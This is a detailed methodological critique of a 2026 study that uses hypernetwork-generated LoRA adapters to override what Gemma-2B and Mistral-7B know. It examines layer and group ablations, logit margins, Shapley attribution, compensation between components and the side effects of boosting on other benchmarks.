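If the software stores α_l separately from A and B, a score computed from A and B alone leaves it out. A late layer with a modest score and a large α_l could then have a larger weight change than layer 14. If the software multiplies α_l into A or B, the score already includes it. Computing the norm of the complete change α_l B_l A_l would avoid the problem. The ablation is unaffected because setting B to zero removes the change whatever the value of α_l.

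In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues write that the hypernetwork "already targets the right layers". Their evidence is that the largest changes are in the middle layers, where earlier research placed the storage of facts. Those could be the right layers for reaching what the model knows about France, but in Gemma the override seems to depend most on the changes to the late layers.

### Removing one layer at a time

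The researchers also removed the adapter from Gemma-2B one layer at a time. For most layers, this reduced override accuracy by 0 to 2 percentage points, but removing it from layers 8, 12 and 14 lost 23%, 23% and 27% "of the total override accuracy".

These three figures could be percentage points, or they could be shares of the original 71.0%, in which case the losses would be about 16, 16 and 19 points. Neither reading fits the 69 questions that the caption specifies. A loss of 27 points would be between 18 and 19 questions, and a loss of 23% of the 49 overrides would be between 11 and 12. The figures do match losses of seven, seven and eight questions out of 30, a sample size that Cheng and colleagues use in several other tests. But with 30 questions, each changed answer would shift the result by 3.3 points, so losses of 1 or 2 points would be impossible. The positions of the peaks are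 probably more reliable than their heights.

The norm ranking puts layers 12 and 14 in the top tier, but layer 8, the third peak, appears in none of Cheng and colleagues' lists for Gemma. Their claim that the ranking "picks exactly this subset" is therefore wrong. Selective Layer Boosting, the method they refer to here, boosts only six or seven layers, so layer 8 could be included only if it took seventh place or displaced one of the usual six. The ranking also selects layers 13, 15, 17 and 18, although removing any one of these caused a drop of about 2 points at most. Six layers picked at random would include at least two of the three peaks about one time in eight, so the overlap is weak evidence that the norm finds the layers that matter.

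The single-layer results also disagree with the group results. None of the three peaks is in the late group, so the separate losses from its eight layers, at most 2 points each, would add up to no more than 16. Removing all eight layers' changes together caused a loss of 53.6 points, perhaps because the late layers can make up for one missing change but not for all of them. In the early group, removing the changes from layers 0–8 caused a loss of only 18.8 points, which is less than the 23 points lost by removing them from layer 8 alone, if the layer 8 figure is in percentage points.

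### Problems with the Mistral results

Mistral-7B has 32 layers, so equal thirds would be roughly layers 0–10, 11–21 and 22–31. Cheng and colleagues instead give its middle group as layers 9–17, the same range as for the 26-layer Gemma. They don't say which layers were in the late group. If it was layers 18–31, it had 14 layers and the middle group had nine. If they reused Gemma's range of 18–25, they never removed the changes in layers 26–31.

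The groups also cover different parts of the two networks. Layers 9–17 run from about 35% to 69% of the way through Gemma but from about 28% to 56% in Mistral, so part of Gemma's middle group lies at a depth that would count as late in Mistral. Cheng and colleagues say that the depth profile depends on the architecture, but the choice of boundaries could produce some of the difference.

Their two lists of Mistral's top layers don't overlap. The list in the analysis of failed overrides contains layers 5, 6 and 8, while the one in the appendix contains 7, 17, 18, 26, 28 and 30. The lists may differ because they use different measures. The text describes the first as a measurement of activation norms, which would depend on the input as well as the weights, while the second ranks layers by the product of the norms of A and B. For Gemma, the first list is 12, 15 and 18, which are all in the appendix's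 list too. If the lists do use different measures, the choice of measure hardly matters for Gemma but moves the peak from one end of the network to the other for Mistral.

Neither list is concentrated in the middle group, where removal did the most damage. The first list is entirely in the early group, where removal did the least. The second has one layer in the early group, one in the middle and four from layer 18 onwards. Three of those four, layers 26, 28 and 30, would not have been removed if the late group ended at layer 25. Mistral's ranking was also less stable than Gemma's, with an average scaled score of 0.74 at the peak layer, compared with 0.98. The Mistral results are therefore a second example of norms and ablation disagreeing, but a poor one, because the layer groups are uncertain and the difference between the middle and late groups could be due to chance.

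The starting score is also uncertain. Mistral with the complete boosted adapter scored 63.8% (44 overrides) in the ablation but 72.5% (50 overrides) in the main results, using the same method on the same 69 questions. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so two runs with identical settings should give nearly identical answers, and Cheng and colleagues do not explain the gap. Starting from the higher score would raise the losses to 18.8 points for the early group, 33.3 for the middle and 26.1 for the late. The order would stay the same, but the early group's loss would nearly double. If some other setting differed during the ablation, however, 63.8% is still the right score to compare with.

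### Errors in the description of the ablation

The caption of the group ablation figure mentions 20 questions, but the text mentions 69. The percentages in the text fit 69 questions but not 20, which would make every score a multiple of 5%. The caption also states that removing any group lowers accuracy below the unboosted baseline. But on the 69 questions, Gemma without its early changes scored 52.2%, above its baseline of 46.4%, and Mistral without its early changes scored 53.6%, equal to its baseline. The caption may describe an earlier, smaller run. Cheng and colleagues published the paper in April 2026 and do not seem to have released a corrected version.

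The text also wrongly describes Gemma's 17.4% without the late changes as "nearly below baseline", when it is 29 points below. It incorrectly claims that removing any single group destroys most of the override in both models. Only removing Gemma's late changes did that. In the other five cases, the model kept 57% to 84% of its overrides.

The boosted adapter that scored 71.0% in this experiment doubles the changes in only a third of the layers and leaves the rest at their normal strength. Cheng and colleagues also infer that boosting only one third of the network would sacrifice much of the override, but they confuse leaving a layer's changes at normal strength with removing them.

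Anyone repeating the experiment also needs to know which Gemma model to use. Cheng and colleagues call the model Gemma-2B and cite the report on the first generation of Gemma. The 2-billion-parameter model in that generation has only 18 layers, so it has no layers 18–25. The Doc-to-LoRA hypernetwork they used generates adapters for gemma-2-2b-it, a second-generation model with 26 layers.

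## How to read a behaviour spread across all depths

Removing the adapter's changes from the early, middle or late layers lowered the number of overrides in both Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that every layer group is causally necessary because each layer's contribution "enters the logit as a sum". But a sum can stay above a threshold after losing one term, so whether a layer group is necessary depends on both how much it adds and how far the total exceeds the threshold.

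### One adapter, three prior margins

Suppose an adapter's early changes add 2 to the adapter margin, its middle changes add 3 and its late changes add 5, for a total of 10. The table shows the model's answer after each removal, with the remaining adapter margin in brackets. The surplus is the adapter margin minus the prior margin.

| Prior margin | Surplus | Without early | Without middle | Without late | Necessary groups |
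|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | Paris (8) | Paris (7) | Paris (5) | All three |
| 6 | 4 | Lyon (8) | Lyon (7) | Paris (5) | Late |
| 4 | 6 | Lyon (8) | Lyon (7) | Lyon (5) | None |

Every row uses the same adapter, whose late changes add two and a half times as much as its early ones. A researcher who tested only questions with a prior margin of 9 might still conclude that the override is spread evenly over the network. At a margin of 6, the override seems to depend on the late layers, and at a margin of 4, no group of layers seems to matter.

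A group of components is necessary for an answer if removing the group changes that answer. This happens exactly when the group's combined contribution to the answer exceeds the answer's lead over the alternative. Khemais (2026) proved this rule in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for a simplified model in which components add vectors to the residual stream and a linear function of the sum decides between two answers.

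Strengthening the adapter makes each of its parts look less necessary. If all the changes in the first row are doubled, the groups add 4, 6 and 10, and the surplus rises from 1 to 11, so removing any one group no longer restores Paris. Cheng and colleagues also tested Conflict-Aware Internalization with a factor of 2.75 instead of 2, which raised Gemma's score on the deep conflicts to 79.7%, but they did not repeat the ablation at that strength. If small surpluses explain why every group seemed necessary, removing the early or late changes should do less harm at 2.75.

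### What a loss of accuracy counts

The accuracy lost by removing a group of changes shows how many overrides had a lead smaller than the group's contribution, but not how large that contribution was. If removing the late changes cuts Lyon's lead by 5.0, the score stays the same when the lead started at 5.1 but falls by one question when it started at 0.1.

Gemma lost 13, 21 and 37 of its 49 overrides when the researchers removed the early, middle and late changes. An adapter whose early, middle and late changes always added 2, 3 and 5 would produce almost the same losses if the prior margins on those 49 questions ranged evenly from 3 to 10. The total of 10 would exceed the margins by 0 to 7, so the three removals would eliminate 14, 21 and 35 overrides. All three groups would be necessary for only the 14 questions with a surplus below 2. Addition and a threshold are therefore enough to explain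 the group results, although the match doesn't confirm the example, since three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three results.

The published totals do not establish that any single question needed all three groups. Gemma's losses add up to 71, so at least 11 of its 49 overrides depended on more than one group, but it is possible that none depended on all three. Of the 49, 36 did not need the early changes, unless removing those changes also created new overrides. In Mistral, the losses of 7, 17 and 12 add up to less than its 44 overrides, so it may be that no override depended on more than one group.

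Reporting logit margins would fill this gap. The experimenter measures Lyon's lead over Paris with the full adapter and again without each group, and the drop in the lead is that group's contribution. In the example, the drops are 2, 3 and 5 whatever the prior margin. Every question then provides information, including those where the answer doesn't change and those where the override had already failed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of measure to study damage to attention heads.

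Cheng and colleagues already measured these logits for the unboosted adapter, so running the same code with B set to zero in one group would give the missing numbers. Because the margins sometimes don't match the written answer, a good report would include both margins and accuracy.

### Single layers and whole groups

Removing the changes from most single layers of Gemma-2B lowered the score by at most about 2 points, and Cheng and colleagues infer that these layers contribute "redundantly". A threshold could produce the same result without redundancy. Suppose eight late layers each add 0.625 to Lyon's margin over Paris, for a total of 5, and Lyon leads by 4 overall. Paris then wins if all eight are removed, but Lyon stays ahead if only one is, because each layer adds less than Lyon's lead. This holds even if no other layer compensates for the one removed.

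The middle group shows the opposite mismatch. The losses from layers 12 and 14 add up to about 35 or 50 points, depending on what the published percentages mean, but removing all nine middle layers' changes together lost only 30.4. This can also happen when contributions add. If two layers each add 2 and the surplus is 1, removing either one loses the override, so adding the two losses counts the same question twice.

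The size of the late mismatch is harder to explain with a threshold. If surpluses are evenly spread, the number of overrides lost with a layer is proportional to what the layer adds. The eight separate losses should then total the group's 53.6 points, or nearly 7 points per layer, but the reported losses total at most 16. Perhaps hardly any question had a surplus small enough for one late layer to matter. The large losses from layers 12 and 14 make this less likely, unless those two layers add far more than any late layer does. The other possibility is that the late changes have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. This comparison is only suggestive because the single-layer figures may come from a smaller set of questions than the group figures.

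Results from pretrained layers suggest the opposite. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on what later layers computed, but second-half layers mattered as much as earlier ones for predicting the next token. If the changes to Gemma's late layers behave similarly, their contributions should be roughly additive. But this experiment skipped whole layers of a much larger model and used only ten math problems.

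### When contributions do not simply add

Interpretability researchers first studied this problem in small models without adapters. In a standard test, GPT-2 small has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, known as name movers, help write the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers Mary's lead over John, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect.

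Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because removing either one changes nothing. Likewise, a layer of Gemma-2B whose removal causes a loss of 0 points could be either. They therefore remove the main components first, then measure how much the effect of removing each remaining component grows. On GPT-2 small, this identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best method using only the intact model scored 0.67. For Gemma-2B, an experimenter could remove the changes from layer 14 and then repeat the single-layer test on the other 25 layers. Layers whose losses grew would be candidates for backups, but a smaller surplus would also increase the losses, so this test needs margins too.

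Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such compensation is usually not a response to damage. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their value on a true statement towards their value on the matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how the contributions of other components changed.

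For 68 of the 81 components that these neurons could affect, the contribution changed linearly with the strength of the neurons' signal. Fifty-two of the 68 were counterweights, which oppose the signal in proportion to its strength. When an ablation removes the signal, this opposition weakens and the verdict regains some of its lead. The counterweights were already opposing the signal in the intact model, so the ablation did not switch them on.

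In the three-group example, suppose the middle changes add 4 directly and a later component always cancels a quarter of that, leaving a contribution of 3. Removing the middle changes then lowers Lyon's lead by 3 whether or not the other groups are present, so the contributions are still additive. They would not be if the later component were a backup that switched on only after a loss.

Ahmad and colleagues found that, in models with two main neurons, slightly changing both at once moved the other components by more than the sum of the separate effects. They tested only one task at one answer position, and the straight-line rule holds only within the range of activations that occurs naturally.

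Their approach would be easy to apply to an adapter. An experimenter could multiply a group's changes by 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and plot Lyon's lead against the multiplier. A straight line would suggest a proportional response, while a sharp bend would suggest a component that switches on at a certain level of damage.

How much compensation to expect in Gemma-2B is unclear. Gupta and colleagues removed attention heads that retrieve the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and divided the result into parts:

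loss at the output = removed contribution − released suppression − backup response − effect of normalization

Released suppression is the counterweight effect, which here comes from heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to give. The backup response is the net change in all other components. Normalization matters because the model rescales the final vector before computing logits. When the researchers removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the model regained 0.97 logits of the removed contribution, with 0.32 coming from released suppression, 0.51 from the backup response, and 0.14 from normalization.

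Smaller models repaired more of the damage. After losing heads that together contributed 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia regained about 0.55 and ended slightly above its original lead. The 12-billion-parameter version was still down by about 0.38. In the models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, other attention heads made up for most of what remained after the released suppression, but in those with 2.8 billion or more, they made up for only about a tenth. Gemma-2B falls between these sizes and belongs to a different family, so the results don't settle which pattern it follows.

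Contributions can also fail to add because one component's output affects another's input. Khemais derives a formula for this interaction between an attention head and the feed-forward block in the same layer, where removing the head changes the block's input and therefore its output. A Doc-to-LoRA adapter changes only the down-projection, the last matrix in its layer. Removing that change doesn't affect the attention or the earlier feed-forward steps in the same layer, but it can alter the input to every later layer. Doc-to-LoRA's changes can therefore interact only across layers, which Khemais's single-layer formula doesn't cover.

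Khemais also found a case where removing more parts reversed the effect. Small transformers learned to look up the value for a key. In format A the query contained the key itself, and in format B it contained a scrambled key that the model had to unscramble. In one model, removing a direction from a single attention head made the model unscramble keys that were already correct. It gave the resulting wrong answer to 93% of format A queries and still answered 96% of format B queries correctly. After directions were also removed from the feed-forward block in the same layer, the model answered format A almost perfectly but stopped unscrambling and failed on 98% of format B queries.

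Across 39 combinations of removed parts, adding up the separate effects of removing each part predicted the models' answers less well when the measured interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). Removing a large group of layers can therefore have a different kind of effect from removing a small part of that group.

The total drop in Lyon's lead when an experimenter removes two groups together would help to separate these explanations:

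| How the groups are related | Drop in Lyon's lead when both are removed |
|---|---|
| Each adds its own share | The sum of the separate drops |
| A later component opposes both in fixed proportion | The sum of the separate drops |
| One makes up for the loss of the other | More than the sum |
| One works only with the other's output | Less than the sum |

### All eight combinations of three groups

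Each of the three groups can be on or off, which gives eight combinations. Cheng and colleagues report four, the full adapter and the three runs that remove one group. The other four are the bare model and the three runs that keep only one group. The table shows Lyon's lead over Paris in all eight for two imaginary adapters, with a prior margin of 9. In the first adapter, the groups add 2, 3 and 5 to Lyon's lead. In the second, no group has any effect unless at least one other is on.

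| Groups kept | Lyon's lead, first adapter | Lyon's lead, second adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | −9 | −9 |
| Early | −7 | −9 |
| Middle | −6 | −9 |
| Late | −4 | −9 |
| Early and middle | −4 | −4 |
| Early and late | −2 | −2 |
| Middle and late | −1 | −1 |
| All | +1 | +1 |

The two adapters give identical results in the four combinations that Cheng and colleagues tested. They also give the same answers in all eight combinations, and the answer is Paris except with the full adapter. The difference between the adapters shows only in the margins of the runs that keep one group.

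With v for Lyon's lead, the interaction between the early and middle groups, when the late group is off, is:

v(early, middle) − v(early) − v(middle) + v(none)

For the first adapter this is −4 + 7 + 6 − 9 = 0, so the contributions of the two groups add. For the second it is −4 + 9 + 9 − 9 = 5, so their whole effect comes from their combination. Testing all eight combinations on the 69 deep conflicts would take only 552 answers per model.

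Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, reduce the eight results to one number per group. The experimenter imagines switching the groups on one at a time, records how much each group changes the result when it joins, and averages over every possible order. *TACTICL* (2026) gives the formula for layers of a network:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

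The sum covers every set S of the other groups, and n is the number of groups. With three groups, the weight is 1/3 when group i joins first or last and 1/6 when it joins after one particular group. The result v can be the margin or simply whether the model answers Lyon, and the choice matters. These are the Shapley values for the adapter that adds 2, 3 and 5:

| Prior margin | Necessary groups | Shares by answer (early, middle, late) | Shares by margin (early, middle, late) |
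|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | All three | 33%, 33%, 33% | 20%, 30%, 50% |
| 6 | Late | 17%, 17%, 67% | 20%, 30%, 50% |
| 4 | None | 17%, 17%, 67% | 20%, 30%, 50% |

At a prior margin of 9, the override happens only once the last group joins. Each group is last in two of the six orders, so the shares by answer are equal thirds even though the contributions are far from equal. The shares by margin are the same in every row. At a prior margin of 4, the late group's changes alone are enough for an override, so the values also give it credit that the removal test misses.

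*All for 1-Bit* (2026) uses Shapley values to decide how far to compress each layer of a language model. The paper's reason is that later layers may amplify, suppress or compensate for an error in an earlier one, so a layer's score should reflect many different states of the other layers.

Averaging over those states also hides how the groups interact. For the adapter whose groups have no effect alone, the shares by margin are about 27%, 32% and 42%, similar to those of the adapter whose contributions add. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an extension, the Shapley–Taylor index, that gives pairs and larger sets their own values. With only three groups, though, publishing all eight margins is simpler.

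Calculating exact values for single layers of Gemma-2B would require about 67 million (2²⁶) combinations, so an experimenter would have to sample random orders. The average over questions may also be misleading. *TACTICL* computed exact values for a model that makes predictions from tables, and found that they varied so much between datasets that no single order for removing layers suited them all. For KID-Bench, it would be worth checking whether the late group has the largest value for most of the 24 facts or only for a few.

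### Carrying the content or keeping the adapter working

A group may contribute a lot to the margin yet contain nothing about Lyon, because the other changes may depend on it to work. The best evidence for this dependence comes from CLIK, the hypernetwork described in *Encode Once, Answer Many*. CLIK generates rank-16 changes for all three feed-forward matrices in each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers. The gate and up projections expand the vector, and the down-projection reduces it.

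The researchers removed parts of the generated adapters, or replaced them with the same parts from another document's adapter, and then asked the model questions from SQuAD. In the table, precision is the share of words in the model's answer that match the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, and F1 combines the two.

| Change to the adapter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
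|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 81.7 | 46.3 |
| Gate and up changes from another document | 33.5 | 76.2 | 40.5 |
| Gate and up changes removed | 11.5 | 29.2 | 13.2 |
| Down-projection A from another document | 38.1 | 81.2 | 44.9 |
| Down-projection B from another document | 6.2 | 21.2 | 8.1 |
| Whole adapter from another document | 5.4 | 19.7 | 7.2 |
| Layers 0–15 removed | 19.0 | 39.0 | 21.1 |
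| Layers 20–34 removed | 14.0 | 61.3 | 19.7 |

Removing the gate and up changes lowered F1 to 13.2, below the 15.1 that Qwen3-4B scored with no adapter. Replacing them with gate and up changes from a different document still gave 40.5, so most of what these changes do is the same for every document. The rest of the adapter needs them because the hypernetwork generated all the parts to work together. The drop after removal therefore does not show that they hold most of what the adapter learned from the document.

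The drop to 8.1 after replacing B in the down-projection may not mean that the document's content is in B. The paper warns that the split between A and B is arbitrary, so a B from one document may not fit an A from another. The researchers tested whether B could hold the content by training a new version, CLIK-B, in which all documents share everything except the down-projection's B. It scored 44.2 on SQuAD, so B can carry nearly all the document-specific information this test requires, at least in a system trained to put it there.

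The adapter raised F1 by 31.2 points over the base model. Removing its changes to the early layers (0–15) lowered F1 by 25.2 points, and removing its changes to the late layers (20–34) lowered it by 26.6. Most of the gain therefore depends on both blocks, as in the Gemma experiment. The two losses add up to 51.8 points, much more than the total gain, so they can't be treated as each block's share of it.

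The answers also failed in different ways. Without the changes to layers 0–15, recall fell by more than half, so the model often left out the correct answer. Without the changes to layers 20–34, recall stayed at 61.3 but precision fell to 14.0, so the answers often contained the correct words among many others. The KID-Bench score is closer to recall than to F1. In CLIK, the shallower layers mattered about twice as much when measured by recall, but the deeper layers mattered slightly more when measured by F1. The choice of grader can therefore affect whether the shallower or deeper layers seem more important.

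SQuAD questions rarely contradict what the model knows, so these results don't show where the model overrides prior knowledge. Doc-to-LoRA doesn't change the gate or up projections, but its down-projection changes also have a large part in common across documents.

### Swapping in another document's adapter

Replacing the late changes with those from the sourdough text, instead of setting them to zero, would separate this shared part from what is specific to Lyon. Each swapped layer should take both A and B from the sourdough adapter, to avoid the mismatched factors in the CLIK experiment.

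Suppose removing the late changes lowers Lyon's lead by 5, but swapping them lowers it by only 1. The late changes would then contribute mostly through their shared part, for example by weakening the model's usual answer or passing on a signal from earlier layers. If swapping them also lowered the lead by 5, their contribution would depend on the Lyon document.

However, the replacement adapter can itself affect the model's answers. With CLIK's complete adapter from another document, Qwen3-4B scored an F1 of 7.2, about half its score with no adapter. In a separate test with adapters from unrelated passages, 5.4% of the model's answers used content from the wrong passage. Using adapters from several unrelated documents would therefore be better than using just one, and the experimenter should also measure the effect of swapping the adapter in all 26 layers.

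A more informative replacement would use the late changes from an adapter trained on "The capital of France has been moved to Marseille." This sentence has the same form as the Lyon sentence and contradicts the same fact, so the two adapters should differ mainly in the city name. The experimenter would swap the Marseille adapter's late changes into the Lyon adapter and ask the model for the capital of France. If the model answered Marseille, the late changes would carry the name of the new capital. If it still answered Lyon, even though removing the late changes had restored Paris, the override would need changes in the late layers but would get the name from earlier ones.

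## What the interventions cost in accuracy

Gemma-2B lost 37 of its 49 overrides without the adapter's changes to its late layers. The ablation measures this loss to find which changes the override needs. A loss of accuracy on other tasks would show that the removal was not specific to the override, so the changes in those layers may do a more general job. In their group ablation, Cheng and colleagues measured only override accuracy, not recall of novel facts or general accuracy.

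### The missing control

Recall of novel facts was 97.1% with the complete boosted adapter. If recall stayed that high without the late changes, Gemma would not need them to use a document's facts in general. If general accuracy were at or above the plain model's, that would rule out broad damage from the remaining changes. Asking the 245 novel questions once for each of the three groups would take only 735 answers per model.

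*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) tested Doc-to-LoRA's adapters for Gemma on ordinary SQuAD questions. With the document's changes to layers 0–7 turned off, the model's F1 score was 63.3 out of 100. The intact adapter scored 75.5 on a different set of SQuAD questions, and the plain model scored about 20 in the original Doc-to-LoRA tests. Roughly three quarters of the adapter's benefit therefore remained, similar to the 36 of 49 overrides that survived without the changes to layers 0–8. This comparison mixes question sets and measures, but it gives no sign that overrides depend on the early changes more than ordinary recall does.

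Derehag's removal was also slightly milder than a full ablation because it left in place a second rank-8 change that Doc-to-LoRA adds, which is the same for every document. It is unclear whether Cheng and colleagues removed this second change.

The closest evidence for the late layers, where the loss of overrides was largest, comes from the CLIK hypernetwork. Removing its changes to layers 20–34 of Qwen3-4B eliminated most of the adapter's benefit on SQuAD. If Gemma behaves similarly, much of the loss in its late layers would also occur with facts that don't contradict the model's prior knowledge.

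### What removing pretrained computation costs

Layer bypass makes specificity harder to establish because it damages the model. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) measured this kind of damage in Falcon-H1-0.5B, which has 36 blocks that each run an attention path and a state-space path (Mamba-2) in parallel and add their outputs. They switched off one type of path in a third of the blocks. This was milder than bypassing whole layers because the other path and the feed-forward computation kept running.

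| Paths removed | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 73.6% | 40% |
| Mamba-2, early third | 25.5% | 29.4% | 2% |
| Mamba-2, middle third | 45.4% | 59.2% | 28% |
| Mamba-2, late third | 53.8% | 67.6% | 16% |
| Attention, early third | 27.8% | 24.4% | 4% |
| Attention, middle third | 44.1% | 55.5% | 0% |
| Attention, late third | 55.3% | 65.9% | 26% |

MMLU (general knowledge) and ARC-Challenge (science) are multiple-choice tests on which guessing scores about 25%. Removing either type of path from the early third brought both scores close to that level. If a model in this state stopped answering Lyon, that would be little evidence about the override, because the model can hardly answer other questions either.

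The late third of the layers mattered least for the multiple-choice tests, whereas Gemma's override depended most on the late adapter changes. These results are compatible because the first concerns pretrained computation and the second, added weights.

Scores on GSM8K, the test of grade-school math, follow a less regular pattern. Removing the late Mamba-2 paths lowered MMLU by only 3 points but cut the math score from 40% to 16%. Borobia and colleagues used only 50 problems for each removal and 100 for the intact model, so the difference between scores of 16% and 28% is six problems and could be due to chance. The math score of zero without the middle attention paths is more striking, because the model still scored 44.1% on MMLU.

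They also ran a random control, removing as many randomly chosen paths as there are Mamba-2 paths in the whole network. The average score over five benchmarks was 20.3%, compared with 19.8% when they removed the Mamba-2 paths. Guessing would also score about 20% on this mix of tests, so both removals probably reduced the model to chance, in which case the comparison can't show whether the choice of paths matters.

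Perplexity has no such floor, and it differed widely between two removals that both lowered MMLU accuracy to between 22% and 23%. Removing all the Mamba-2 paths raised perplexity from 5.6 to 295, while removing all the attention paths raised it to only 17.7.

### Scoring probabilities or written answers

The scoring method can also change which layers seem to matter. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored each damaged model on MMLU in three ways. Two were likelihood methods, which compare the probabilities the model gives to the available answers. With these, only removing the earliest layers caused large drops. Removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops when the model had to write its answer, which was the third method.

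The benchmark was the same each time, so the difference comes from the scoring. Song and colleagues conclude that writing an answer requires reasoning and coherence that likelihood scores don't test. A simpler explanation for part of the difference could be that the model still prefers the right option but fails to write it in a form the grader recognizes.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and retrained the pruned model on answers that the intact model had written. The retrained model recovered nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood, but only 63.4% on tests that required written answers. The written tests covered different tasks, including math and coding, so the effect of the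 scoring method can't be separated from the difficulty of the tasks.

In another experiment, they gave Llama 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of the network made the correct token much less likely. The model had therefore lost some ability to calculate, which suggests that the gap isn't only about writing long answers.

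KID-Bench grades written answers, whereas the prior and adapter margins compare logits at one position. If adapter changes behave like pretrained layers in this respect, the late layers could appear less important in an ablation scored by margins than in one scored by written answers. This is a guess, since neither Song and colleagues nor Shrestha and colleagues removed adapters, but it is another reason to report both measures.

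### Selective and global boosting

Selective Layer Boosting uses norms to find the quarter of layers with the largest weight changes, then amplifies them. Cheng and colleagues used 200 SQuAD questions to compare its side effects with those of boosting every layer. Each adapter came from the passage that contained the answer, so the test measures how well the model can still use ordinary information from a document.

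| Boosting factor | F1, top quarter of layers | F1, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no boost) | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 1.75 | 69.6 | 68.2 |
| 2.5 | 63.9 | 59.3 |
| 3 | 64.2 | 47.5 |

The difference in accuracy between selective and global boosting is 1.3 points at the usual factor of 1.75, which could easily be chance. At a factor of 3, selective boosting is ahead by about 17 points. Cheng and colleagues report this advantage as about 22 points, but that is how far global boosting fell below the unboosted score.

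The result doesn't show that the norm picks the right layers, because boosting any quarter of the network might do less harm than boosting all of it. The proper comparison is with a random quarter, which was run only on KID-Bench. There, boosting the top, bottom or a random quarter left recall of novel facts within 3 points of the baseline.

They give two incompatible accounts of global boosting at a factor of 2. In the comparison above, they write that it stays within about 4 points of the baseline up to that factor. Elsewhere they report that the same factor lowered F1 from 73.0 to 21.7, while selective boosting at 1.75 raised it to 76.0. They later attribute a 3-point improvement from selective boosting to chance in a subset of 50 questions, so the drop to 21.7 may come from that subset too. But chance could not explain a drop of 51 points in one run and about 4 in the other.

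The run with the collapse may have doubled both A and B, which would multiply the weight change by 4. Extrapolating linearly from the global scores at factors of 2.5 and 3 gives about 24 at a factor of 4, close to the reported 21.7. Whatever the cause, the lower figure shouldn't count as evidence about a factor of 2.

Accuracy was less sensitive to the interventions on KID-Bench's novel facts than on SQuAD. On 120 novel-fact questions, boosting the top quarter of Gemma's layers by 3 lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 96.7%, a loss of three questions. In Mistral-7B, the same boost raised accuracy from 95.8% to 98.3%. Most novel documents are very short, and a model that answers nearly every question correctly may score the correct answer far enough above the alternatives that some damage doesn't change its response.

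### Questions unrelated to the document

A boosted adapter can also change answers to questions unrelated to its document. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They averaged the results over three unrelated conflict documents. The last row adds the relevance gate, which can switch the adapter off.

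| Setting | TruthfulQA, Gemma | TruthfulQA, Mistral | GSM8K, Gemma | GSM8K, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 31.5% | 65.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| Unboosted adapter | 28.0% | 66.7% | 13.5% | 10.8% |
| Selective Layer Boosting | 23.3% | 67.5% | 13.8% | 11.0% |
| Conflict-Aware Internalization | 20.2% | 68.0% | 13.8% | 11.3% |
| Conflict-Aware Internalization with gate | 31.2% | 65.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% |

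Conflict-Aware Internalization lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by 11.3 points, to about the level of guessing. The unboosted adapter accounts for 3.5 of those points and boosting for the other 7.8. Mistral's score didn't fall. It's hard to judge damage from the math results because both models started so low, at 10% and 13%.

Gemma's accuracy on 20 questions about counterintuitive facts also fell from 60% to 44%, a drop of about three questions. Cheng and colleagues think the adapter pushes the model towards the more probable, intuitive answer, but they didn't test this directly. If the boosted adapter only added noise to the logits, scores would also fall on questions where the correct answer had a small lead.

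The other tests showed little loss of accuracy, but they had few questions, and most were easy. Gemma correctly answered 14 of 15 questions about well-known facts without an adapter and an average of 13.7 with Conflict-Aware Internalization. On 26 multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU, it averaged 23 correct answers with and without the method. Its accuracy on a set of math word problems rose from 75% to 80% with the method.

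These results do not contradict the fall on TruthfulQA. On easy questions, the correct answer probably scores far above the alternatives, so a disturbance that changes answers to harder questions can leave the easy ones unaffected. Averaging over more documents doesn't solve this if the questions stay the same.

### The relevance gate

To avoid these losses, Cheng and colleagues added a gate that compares the words of the question with those of the document. It ignores common words and any with fewer than four letters. If no words match, the original model answers without the adapter. Otherwise, Conflict-Aware Internalization runs as usual.

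The gate let through 66 of the 69 deep-conflict questions on both Gemma and Mistral. Override accuracy stayed at 71.0% on Gemma and fell from 72.5% to 71.0% on Mistral. The boosted adapter is still as disruptive as before when it runs, but the gate kept it from running on nearly all the unrelated questions, so the scores in the last row of the table almost exactly match those with no adapter.

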